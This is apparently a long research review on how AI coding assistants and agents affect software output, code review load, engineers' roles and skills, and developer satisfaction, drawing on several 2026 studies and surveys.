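Three studies from 2026 have such records. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list their work. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because some took longer over security checks, legal approval and trials. Chen and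 Stratton compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This staggered difference-in-differences design isolates the effect of AI only if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits (labelled sets of saved changes) and opened 23% more pull requests. Coding assistants had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%), of which only the rise in commits was statistically significant. These averages include engineers who never opened the tools, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

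In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on AI spending. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

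Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the increase grew as they used it more. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its old level by April 2026. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at once in early 2026. It could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI, so the true effect of AI is between about 1.5x and 2.09x.

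The top quarter of AI users roughly tripled their pull requests, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of being productive, so this doesn't prove that light users would triple their output by using AI more. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits accounts from engineers who find agents much less useful on old systems.

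A public target gives engineers a reason to split one pull request into two, but he and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so each pull request cost more than ten times as much in AI fees.

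Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same week may have used it privately. Completion tools raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

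### How much of it reaches users

The number of releases rose far less than the amount of code. The table gives Demirer and colleagues' estimates for developers who use all three kinds of tool, compared with what they would have produced without AI.

| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
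| Releases | 1.3x |

Completion tools added 10% to releases, and agents working alongside the developer added 20%. Together these account for the 30% increase, so agents that work alone probably added few releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling software production as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. An elasticity of 0 would mean that a stage needs them in fixed proportions, and METR's square-root rule corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At 0.25, a large increase in code adds little finished software unless people also put more work into the later stages.

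More releases did not bring more use. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading free software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications had risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, a little on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. They may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which.

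Chen and Stratton measured finished work inside firms by counting completed Jira tasks and completed epics, the larger projects that tasks belong to. A task is normally completed once its code is running in the live system. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted AI, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%, about half the rise in pull requests, but a real gain of 5% or 10% is still possible.

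If AI led teams to put more into each task, the number of tasks completed would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. A productivity gain could also leave output flat if firms employed fewer engineers. They found no significant fall in employment, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

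| Study | Pull requests | Finished output | What the measures miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | 1.23x after firms adopted agents | No significant rise in completed tasks, and at most 1.12x | How useful each task was, and how much each engineer used AI |
| He and colleagues | 1.5x to 2.09x | Not measured beyond merged code | Whether customers gained anything, and faults that nobody had yet found |
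| Demirer and colleagues | 2.5x | 1.3x as many releases, with no rise in use of new applications | Software that companies build for their own use, and the size of each release |

All three studies show a clear increase in code, and the two that also measure finished work show a much smaller increase in it. This is the best-supported finding about AI and software output so far. The studies differ on the size of the increase in code mostly because they cover different people. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had chosen to adopt the tools, many of them on small public projects, while Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms. He and colleagues studied a company with an unlimited budget and many new projects, and they regard its results as a better guide to the upper limit than to the average.

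None of the three studies assigned AI at random, so eager adopters could still have been about to speed up anyway. That would make the effect on code look too large, but it would not easily explain why the effect on releases is smaller than the effect on code.

### The queue for review

Much of the loss seems to happen at code review, which becomes a bottleneck when engineers write code faster than others can check it. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report in which teams describe pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability.

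He and colleagues describe a company that responded to this pressure by relying more on AI reviewers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

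Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% before the order to 21% by the end. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Because more people were reviewing, the number of pull requests that received a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, but the total number to review tripled. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

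So far the company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the revert rate is weak evidence about code that will be in use for years, because engineers revert a change only when they notice a problem, and they may notice fewer problems when fewer people read the code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

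### Eight times the code

Kwa uses a square-root formula to convert Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into a gain of about 2.8x for researchers. He has tested how much this estimate depends on the formula. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to explain the extra code. Researchers would then have cut coding to 17% of their time, for an overall gain of 2.75x. If the two substitute easily, with an elasticity of 2, coding need only be 4.8 times as fast, but it would now fill 83% of their time, and the gain would be 2.91x. When the rise in code is close to eightfold, these differences in speed and time almost cancel out, so the gain stays near 2.8x across this range of elasticities.

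If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their code, because the other half of their work would have to double too. An eightfold rise would be impossible, so the formula at the start of this section can't apply to Anthropic's researchers, who must have changed the mix of what they do.

Lines of code can overstate output if AI writes wordier code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4 times. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, he gets a gain of 1.84x to 2.08x. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the spring. AI was already writing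 most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doesn't think newer models are much wordier, so he doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise than he has allowed for.

His reply deals well with code that takes more lines to do the same thing, but less well with code that nobody needed. Kwa argues that unneeded code must be worth at least 4% as much per line as ordinary code, because few people get more than a 25-fold speedup on it and they still choose to write it. That minimum is low, and the problem could be large. The developers studied by Demirer and colleagues produced 17.3 times as many lines, for which the square-root formula would predict a gain of 4.2x, but only 1.3 times as many releases. Researchers are not app developers, and a release may contain more than it used to, but the gap between 4.2x and 1.3x is too wide to dismiss.

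The two analyses also disagree about how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa concludes that the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least 0.5, compared with Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25. With an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's formula implies that coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, which is hard to believe. If real code output rose only 4.4 times, coding would have to be about 30 times as fast, which is high but conceivable. The conclusion that researchers can easily turn extra code into research therefore depends on how much of the code is padding, which Anthropic has the data to check.

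### Delivery speed and stability

DORA's newest annual report, *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), covers the last stage, when teams release software and find out whether it works. DORA measures throughput (how quickly and efficiently teams release changes) and instability (how often releases go wrong). In 2024, teams that used more AI reported lower throughput. In 2025, they reported higher throughput but also higher instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted for speed but the systems around them have not yet adapted.

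Both findings come from survey answers. DORA, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), estimates how the answers of two people with the same traits, environment and processes would differ if one used more AI. The change between 2024 and 2025 could reflect better tools, teams learning to use them, or respondents becoming more optimistic.

A small rise in the failure rate can matter when teams release more often. In DORA's model, the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6%, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI. If a team went from 100 releases a quarter to 130, as Demirer and colleagues' estimate would suggest, its failed releases would rise from 5 to about 7.8. It would have about 29% more working releases and 56% more failures to repair.

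The same post gives much worse figures, with incidents per pull request up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would be opening fewer than half as many pull requests as before, which contradicts the rise in throughput. The two figures probably come from different groups of teams or different ways of averaging, and can't be combined.

DORA's survey shows more instability while He and colleagues' records show a steady revert rate, and both can be true because instability and reverts are different measures. A team can repair a failed release with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and a fault in production may come from several changes that each looked harmless.

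### Have firms had time to reorganise?

Defenders of AI's larger promises reply that firms have bought the tools but not yet changed how they work. Firms similarly invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, and He and colleagues cite research finding that this investment raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff. DORA's 2026 report describes a similar delay for AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), a podcast on software delivery, DORA expects productivity to dip for one to three months after adoption before it rises.

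Some evidence supports this reply. The company that ordered a doubling took ten months to reach it. Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged changes and then revised its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Few firms seem to have gone as far. Hale's *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* (2026) reports that companies still use AI mostly to write code faster. Chen and Stratton's data stop in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for only a few months, so their estimate may miss later gains.

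Waiting may not be enough, though. Completion tools have been available since 2021 and take little reorganisation to use, yet in Demirer and colleagues' data they raised commits by 36% and releases by only 10%. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average gain changed little after the first month, at 1.32x after three months, 1.27x after six and 1.41x after nine. Gains differed between developers according to how heavily they used AI, not how long they had had it.

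The company reorganised mostly by having AI review the code that people no longer had time to read. If the AI reviewers are good enough, this removes the bottleneck and code will reach customers faster with little downside. If they aren't, some defects will be found only when the code fails in production. The quality measures used by He et al. are too coarse to show which is happening.

Reorganising an engineering team also can't create demand for what the team builds. The new applications that Demirer and colleagues counted had passed through every stage of development, yet many had hardly any users. Companies' internal software, which the study leaves out, usually has users waiting for it. In the shop's case, customers who had asked for a saved basket would use it as soon as it worked, so they would benefit from faster development.

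## Where do engineers say their own value now lies?

Engineers who work with coding agents mostly say their value now lies more in deciding what to build and judging whether it works than in writing the code. In 2023, when GitHub interviewed developers about handing more work to AI, one asked, "If I'm not writing the code, what am I doing?" GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* describes a second round of interviews in 2025 with 22 full-time engineers, all of whom used AI for more than half of their coding. They saw themselves as creative directors of code, who set the goals, architecture and standards and then check the results. GitHub sells Copilot and picked only heavy users, so the interviews show the views of enthusiasts, which most engineers may not share.

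### What has lost value

Engineers say that writing code by hand has lost the most value. In *How my software engineering workflow has changed in the past year* (SwiftRocks, early 2026), an engineer estimates that prompting Claude now makes up 95% of the job, whereas a year earlier they mostly used line completion. The engineer Ostrowski recalls that the best engineer in the room used to be the one who could implement anything, and thinks agents have made much of that ability less valuable. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, who has "never found coding more fun" but says that the skill he spent tens of thousands of hours on is becoming a commodity.

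Some engineers also see less value in deep knowledge of a single tool and in remembering commands and syntax. The SwiftRocks engineer says that specialising in one platform or language was a popular career path a decade ago but is now a poor one, because anyone can guide a model to the same result with a fraction of the experience. One Anthropic employee said they did not know Git or Linux well and relied on Claude to make up for it. Another was glad to have learned how to program linked lists (a basic way of storing data) but no longer thought it important, since modern programming languages provide them.

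Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) used ratings to measure some of these changes in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Between June and September 2026, 48 people rated their agreement with 26 statements, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The group included 33 software engineers, 9 students and 6 researchers or teachers.

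| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I break a large problem into smaller parts first | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| I lose track of what some code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

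The last two rows barely changed, which is surprising when so many engineers say they have stopped writing code. Some respondents may have counted code that AI wrote at their direction. The sample is small, and people had to remember what working without AI was like, but the biggest differences are too large to be noise.

### What has gained value

The abilities that engineers say have gained value are mostly those an agent needs from the person directing it. Ostrowski puts deciding what to build and why first, and stating it exactly comes next. Osmani (2026), in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, describes having the AI question him until the requirements and unusual cases are settled, and only then asking it for a plan and code. For the shop's saved basket, somebody would notice during that questioning that nobody had decided what happens if a price changes overnight.

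GitHub's interviewees added system design, because an agent works more reliably inside clear boundaries. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* makes the same argument about the whole profession, predicting that value will move to architecture, quality goals and verification. The SwiftRocks engineer stresses knowledge of the business, because while the AI handles the details of the code, an engineer who knows the company's other products can check that the new code fits in with them.

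Spotting wrong output takes experience. A security engineer at Anthropic said that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a talented junior engineer who doesn't yet know what can go wrong. Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. Osmani, who works at Google, writes, "I remain the accountable engineer," and merges code only once he understands it.

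These accounts don't measure value. Nobody in them compares salaries, for instance. People also tend to think highly of whatever part of the job they still do. Senior engineers did most of these things before AI, so the list could also describe what they have always valued in themselves. And although engineers say design is one of the abilities that now matter most, Mali and colleagues' respondents reported much less control over design with AI than without it.

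### The product engineer

Some engineers have started to call the new role "product engineer". Ostrowski says a product engineer owns "the decision, not the keystrokes". They decide what to build, shape how it feels to use and judge when it is finished, while an agent does most of the work in between. At the online shop, one person might talk to customers, choose the rule for overnight price changes, have an agent build the saved basket, and then watch whether customers use it. A product manager, a designer and one or two engineers used to share that work.

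mattjegan, an engineer who blogs about the change, explains why the roles are merging. An engineer with an agent finishes the coding quickly and then has to wait for a business analyst, designer or product manager. The engineers who gain most have learned enough of those jobs to keep their agents busy, much as a manager keeps a team from getting stuck. Northwestern's *The Rise of Product Engineers* describes movement in the other direction too. Teams now write their coding conventions into files that agents read, so colleagues from outside engineering can produce code that fits the project.

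The title remains vague. Tessl's *The AI Product Engineer* warns that on a small team, the title can quietly come to include product management, design and testing. The SwiftRocks engineer predicts that companies will soon require everyone to work this way, which would be easier for senior engineers, many of whom already do, than for junior ones. These accounts come from practitioners and from organisations that sell tools or courses, and none of them reports how many engineers have taken on the wider job.

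### Will judgement stay scarce?

Ostrowski says no model will judge for an engineer whether a product is finished. Other engineers expect models to do so before long, which would make the advantage of human judgement temporary.

The case for judgement rests on the idea that when one input to the work becomes more plentiful, the others become more valuable. METR's square-root rule illustrates this, if its documents stand for decisions about what to build. Before AI, a day with four decisions and four pull requests is worth 4, and a fifth decision would add 0.47. Once AI raises the pull requests to eight, a fifth decision adds 0.67. But if models also make good decisions, bringing the day to eight of each, another decision adds only 0.49. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, since they disagree only about whether, and how soon, models will learn to decide well.

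The best evidence that human judgement matters now is Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, summarised in *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Sessions in which the person seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone else. When work ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for others.

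The gap is large, but Anthropic rated people's expertise from the same sessions, using signs such as how precise their instructions were and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. A session that happened to go well could therefore make its user look more expert. The analysis also left out agents that run unattended, where human judgement matters least. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that judgement has replaced code production as the scarce human skill, though it covers what people do today and can't show what models will do later.

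One reason to think the advantage is temporary is how quickly engineers have handed over work they once kept. At Anthropic, design and planning grew from 1% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to 10% that August. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per session. Staff said they kept decisions about strategy and "taste" for themselves, but many said the boundary kept shifting. One compared the change to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

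Models have also become far more capable. Quispe and Xu (2026) report in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that the best model in late 2023 solved 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems from public software projects. The best model in May 2025 solved over 70% of a human-checked version. But somebody has already found and described each problem in SWE-bench, so the test measures how well models carry out a task more than how well they choose one.

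The evidence for a human advantage in 2026 is stronger than the evidence that it will last. More delegation shows that engineers trust models with more decisions, but it doesn't show that models make those decisions as well as engineers do. A better test of whether the advantage will last would compare novices and experts on the same tasks with successive models. If the gap in success shrank, models would be supplying the judgement that novices lack.

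### An experiment on learning a new library

An engineer who checks an agent's work needs to understand code, and people have traditionally learned that by writing it. Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI interferes with this learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026) is the full account of their randomised trial, which Anthropic summarised. In the trial, 52 developers learned Trio, a Python library that was new to them all and that helps a program do several things at once, such as downloading files while responding to the user.

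After a warm-up, each developer had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then code that fetched records and handled any that were missing. Half the developers had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce a full correct answer. The other half had no AI. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible, then quizzed them, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

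Quiz scores averaged 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner. That difference could easily be chance, although everyone with AI completed the second task and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

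The gap was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so. The researchers also sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
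| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom half of the table averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top half averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may therefore prevent most of the loss. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked more questions may have been more curious or capable people who would have scored well anyway. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, warns that these groups are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

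Anthropic, which supported the research, calls the sample mostly junior, but more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. Participants with AI scored lower on the quiz at every level of experience. All participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they remembered a month later. They were also told to hurry, which gave those with AI less reason to study the assistant's answers. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes its users slower and dumber, as many people concluded. It doesn't prove that AI makes them slower, since the AI group was, if anything, slightly faster.

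Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning, but they suggest that it helps less when people have it do the work for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their scores on later tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to put an average person ahead of about 61% of those who had no assistant. Most of the gain lasted a week, but people who had used the assistant to write text for them lost it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people did better with AI and then worse without it, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

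None of these results comes from long-term use of coding agents at work. Anthropic expects agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did, because they leave the engineer with even less to do. In the student trial by Balepur and colleagues, those with an agent understood their own code less well, which supports this view.

### Losing skills and gaining range

Engineers describe losing depth and gaining breadth, sometimes in the same interview. When Anthropic interviewed 53 of its staff in 2025, one said that debugging hard problems by hand used to teach them how the system worked, because they had to read a lot of code that turned out not to matter. With Claude, they now go straight to the problem. The SwiftRocks engineer delivers more than ever but no longer feels that they understand the work or are learning anything.

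Others at Anthropic were not worried about losing their skills. One said their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if necessary. Another said that people who fear getting rusty assume coding will someday return to how it was, and doubted that it would. Several thought they were learning faster because they could try out more ideas.

Anthropic's staff also took on work they would once have left to specialists. One engineer who normally worked on the systems behind an application used Claude to build a complex user interface, and had to tell the surprised designers that Claude made it. Quispe and Xu found the same broadening in the public GitHub records of 5,346 developers. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first saved change that listed Claude as co-author. In that month, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from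 an average of 0.9 beforehand. Developers who had previously worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range.

Quispe and Xu describe this as an expansion of what developers can produce, not of what they know. Someone who has an agent write a Rust program hasn't necessarily learned Rust. About two-thirds of the rise remained after they removed every change that listed Claude as co-author, which could reflect some learning or unlabeled AI help. Some of the rise may not be caused by the agent, because a developer who had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language would have had a good reason to install Claude Code that month.

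### Learning to judge code

Fading skills matter because engineers need them to check the agent's work. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision, because using Claude well requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. One senior engineer there said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned "the hard way", and that if they were starting out now, they would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

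*From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of 10 junior and 10 senior engineers, suggests that juniors are aware of the problem. Seniors rated their confidence in evaluating AI-generated code between 3 and 5 out of 5, and juniors between 2 and 5. Both groups tended to give AI small tasks whose results they could check. One junior would not use AI for anything they couldn't do alone, which protects against bad code but also excludes the tasks that would teach them the most.

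Even so, early-career engineers rely on AI to learn. In the February 2026 survey behind Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, 64% of almost 900 respondents used AI for learning, up from 44% in 2025. Early-career developers turned to it first more often (36%) than experienced ones (29%), who were about as likely to start with technical documentation. A Brookings essay warns that AI could remove the conditions in which a generation would have built expertise. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that junior hiring has fallen relative to experienced hiring in jobs that involve more coding, so fewer beginners may get the chance to build expertise at work.

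The remedies so far are modest. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp. Osmani asks the AI to add comments explaining convoluted code, or rewrites the code more simply himself. He believes that careful review keeps his instincts sharp, but one of Newport's readers spent days reviewing an agent's fix and could barely explain it a week later. Claude Code and ChatGPT have learning modes meant to help users understand the answers.

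Teams have also tried to get engineers learning from each other again. Several people at Anthropic said that juniors now ask Claude questions they used to take to senior colleagues, though about half of interviewees thought collaboration had not changed. Fung, an engineering leader there, told Fortune (2026) that working mainly with agents had started to feel lonely, so the Claude Code team set up hackathons and pair-programming lunches. She considers both a success and says she learns something whenever she watches a colleague work. Nobody has tested whether any of these habits makes engineers better at finding faults in an agent's code.

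### Do senior or junior engineers gain more?

MIT Sloan describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer in which less experienced developers were more likely to use a coding assistant and gained more productivity from it. This makes sense, since an expert could often have written the suggested code without help.

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that less experienced people accept more suggestions from completion tools, but agents seemed to reverse this. It describes a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, in which an extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary that Cursor published, says that experienced developers also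 write more plans before coding. LeadDev reports that they more often ask the agent to explain code or draw up a plan. Better instructions could explain why they accept more of the result. But the difference is small, and accepting code doesn't show that it was good or saved time.

Records of finished code changes do not clearly show that AI helps senior engineers more than others. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised merged pull requests by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the rank above senior. The differences between ranks were not statistically significant. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's similar agent merged about 24%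 more pull requests than they otherwise would have. More junior engineers and more senior managers gained the most.

Seniority may be the wrong thing to measure. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a novice. Understanding the task could matter a great deal even if job title matters little, because people at every rank work on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Pull requests also don't measure quality, where experience might show most.

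Experienced programmers report a bigger change in the work itself. When Mali and colleagues averaged all 26 ratings, scored so that higher was better, people with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it. Those with less experience rated it only 0.10 points lower, but there were only 14 of them, and most had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had less to compare it with.

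### Work that non-engineers now do themselves

Some people who use coding agents have never worked as engineers. At Anthropic, about half of non-technical employees' Claude Code use in August 2025 was for debugging, such as troubleshooting network problems, and 13% was for data science. In the company's June 2026 analysis, people in nearly every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers did. But they presumably chose tasks within their reach, and a script for one person's spreadsheet is much easier to build than a service that thousands of customers depend on.

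He and colleagues found the largest gain, about 86%, among managers. They think AI lets managers who had shipped little code contribute more. Because these managers started from a low level, even a large percentage gain could mean few pull requests.

In *How this affects the traditional PM role*, Gojko predicts that within five years everyone will be a product manager. He means that specialists in the customer's business will build their own prototypes with agents, while developers take over much of the product manager's job. The SwiftRocks engineer agrees that roles are merging but thinks it is ridiculous to expect a product manager who has never programmed to build a billion-dollar business with agents, because models still need instructions from someone who knows what they are doing.

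Both predictions could be right if prototypes need less engineering knowledge than finished products. A manager at the online shop could probably have an agent build a prototype of the saved basket in an afternoon, and see whether it did what customers had asked for. The manager would be much less likely to notice if the code let one customer open another's basket.

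## How do engineers feel about their work and their job prospects?

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62% of software developers had a favourable view of using AI tools in their work, but only 22% were happy in their jobs. Another 33% were unhappy, and the other 45% were in a middle group that Stack Overflow calls complacent.

### Satisfaction and opinions of AI since 2023

| Year | Happy at work | Complacent | Not happy | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable to AI |
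|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 77% | no figure |
| 2024 | 20.2% | 47.7% | 32.1% | 72.0% | 6.4% |
| 2025 | 24.5% | 47.1% | 28.4% | 59.7% | 20.4% |
| 2026 | 22.2% | 45.1% | 32.6% | 62.0% | 21.5% |

The figures come from Stack Overflow, except the one for 2023, which Uspenski gives in *80% of developers are unhappy*. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports the opinions about AI for 2024 and 2025.

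Developers' job satisfaction fell between 2025 and 2026, but only to about its 2024 level. From 2024 to 2026, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% to 83%. AI therefore can't have made developers much less satisfied overall unless something else raised their satisfaction by a similar amount.

Yearly changes in job satisfaction don't match changes in opinions of AI either. Satisfaction rose in 2025, when AI use was growing fastest and opinions of AI became much worse. Stack Overflow thought higher pay in certain roles was the likely reason satisfaction rose. Satisfaction fell in 2026, although opinions of AI had improved slightly.

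Agents could still have caused the latest fall, since they spread through the profession mainly between the last two surveys. Comparing the satisfaction of agent users and non-users would be a better test, and Stack Overflow has said it will release the full data. It found that 71% of daily AI users view AI favourably, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it every day.

Both series have weaknesses. The number of people who answered the satisfaction question fell from 29,126 in 2024 to 18,876 in 2026, and nobody knows whether unhappy people were more or less likely to stop responding. Unfavourable opinions of AI rose from 6% to 20% in a single year, a jump so large that it suggests Stack Overflow may have asked a different group or changed the answer options. The company benefits both from the spread of AI and from doubts about its reliability, because it sells advertising, a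 knowledge product for businesses that use AI, and licences to its archive for AI developers.

### Layoffs and burnout

Tech workers were unhappy before coding agents existed. Fortune (2024) reported that their satisfaction had reached its lowest level since 2020, according to BambooHR, which sells personnel software. Most of the decline came from layoffs and the threat of more. Stack Overflow names layoffs and AI as reasons employers now have more bargaining power than developers, who could find work easily before 2020. In its 2024 survey, 62% of professional developers complained about technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder.

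When Stack Overflow asked developers in 2025 to rank what made them satisfied, they put autonomy first, pay second and solving real problems third. Working with new technology came eighth. This suggests that AI influences engineers' satisfaction more by changing their autonomy and pay than by giving them a new tool to work with.

Job insecurity is common. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* surveyed 5,463 developers between July and September. A quarter had been laid off at some point, and nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months. The published counts show about half viewing AI positively and 39% negatively, though Devographics' written summary gives the negative share as 42%.

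Devographics, which surveys web developers every year, also asked them about their recent state of mind for the first time. Of those who answered, 66% had lost motivation or interest in work, 60% had become more cynical about their work or industry, and 51% had trouble focusing on tasks they used to enjoy. These percentages may be too high, because almost a fifth of respondents skipped the question, and people with none of the listed problems had little to tick. If everyone who skipped it had none of these problems, the share who had lost motivation or interest would be 54%.

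In the same survey, about 62% of respondents said they had burned out at some point in their careers, the same share as a year earlier. A lifetime figure changes slowly, so it could easily stay flat even if burnout had recently increased.

In Segal and Rachitsky's (2026) survey, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, 55.7% of respondents described themselves as at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7% a year before. Many respondents were product managers, designers and founders, so the figure describes the tech industry as a whole more than engineers in particular. The strongest predictor of burnout was how effective respondents thought their manager was, ahead of their role, company size and feelings about AI. Rachitsky publishes a newsletter for people who build products and sells subscriptions that come with free access to AI tools such as Cursor.

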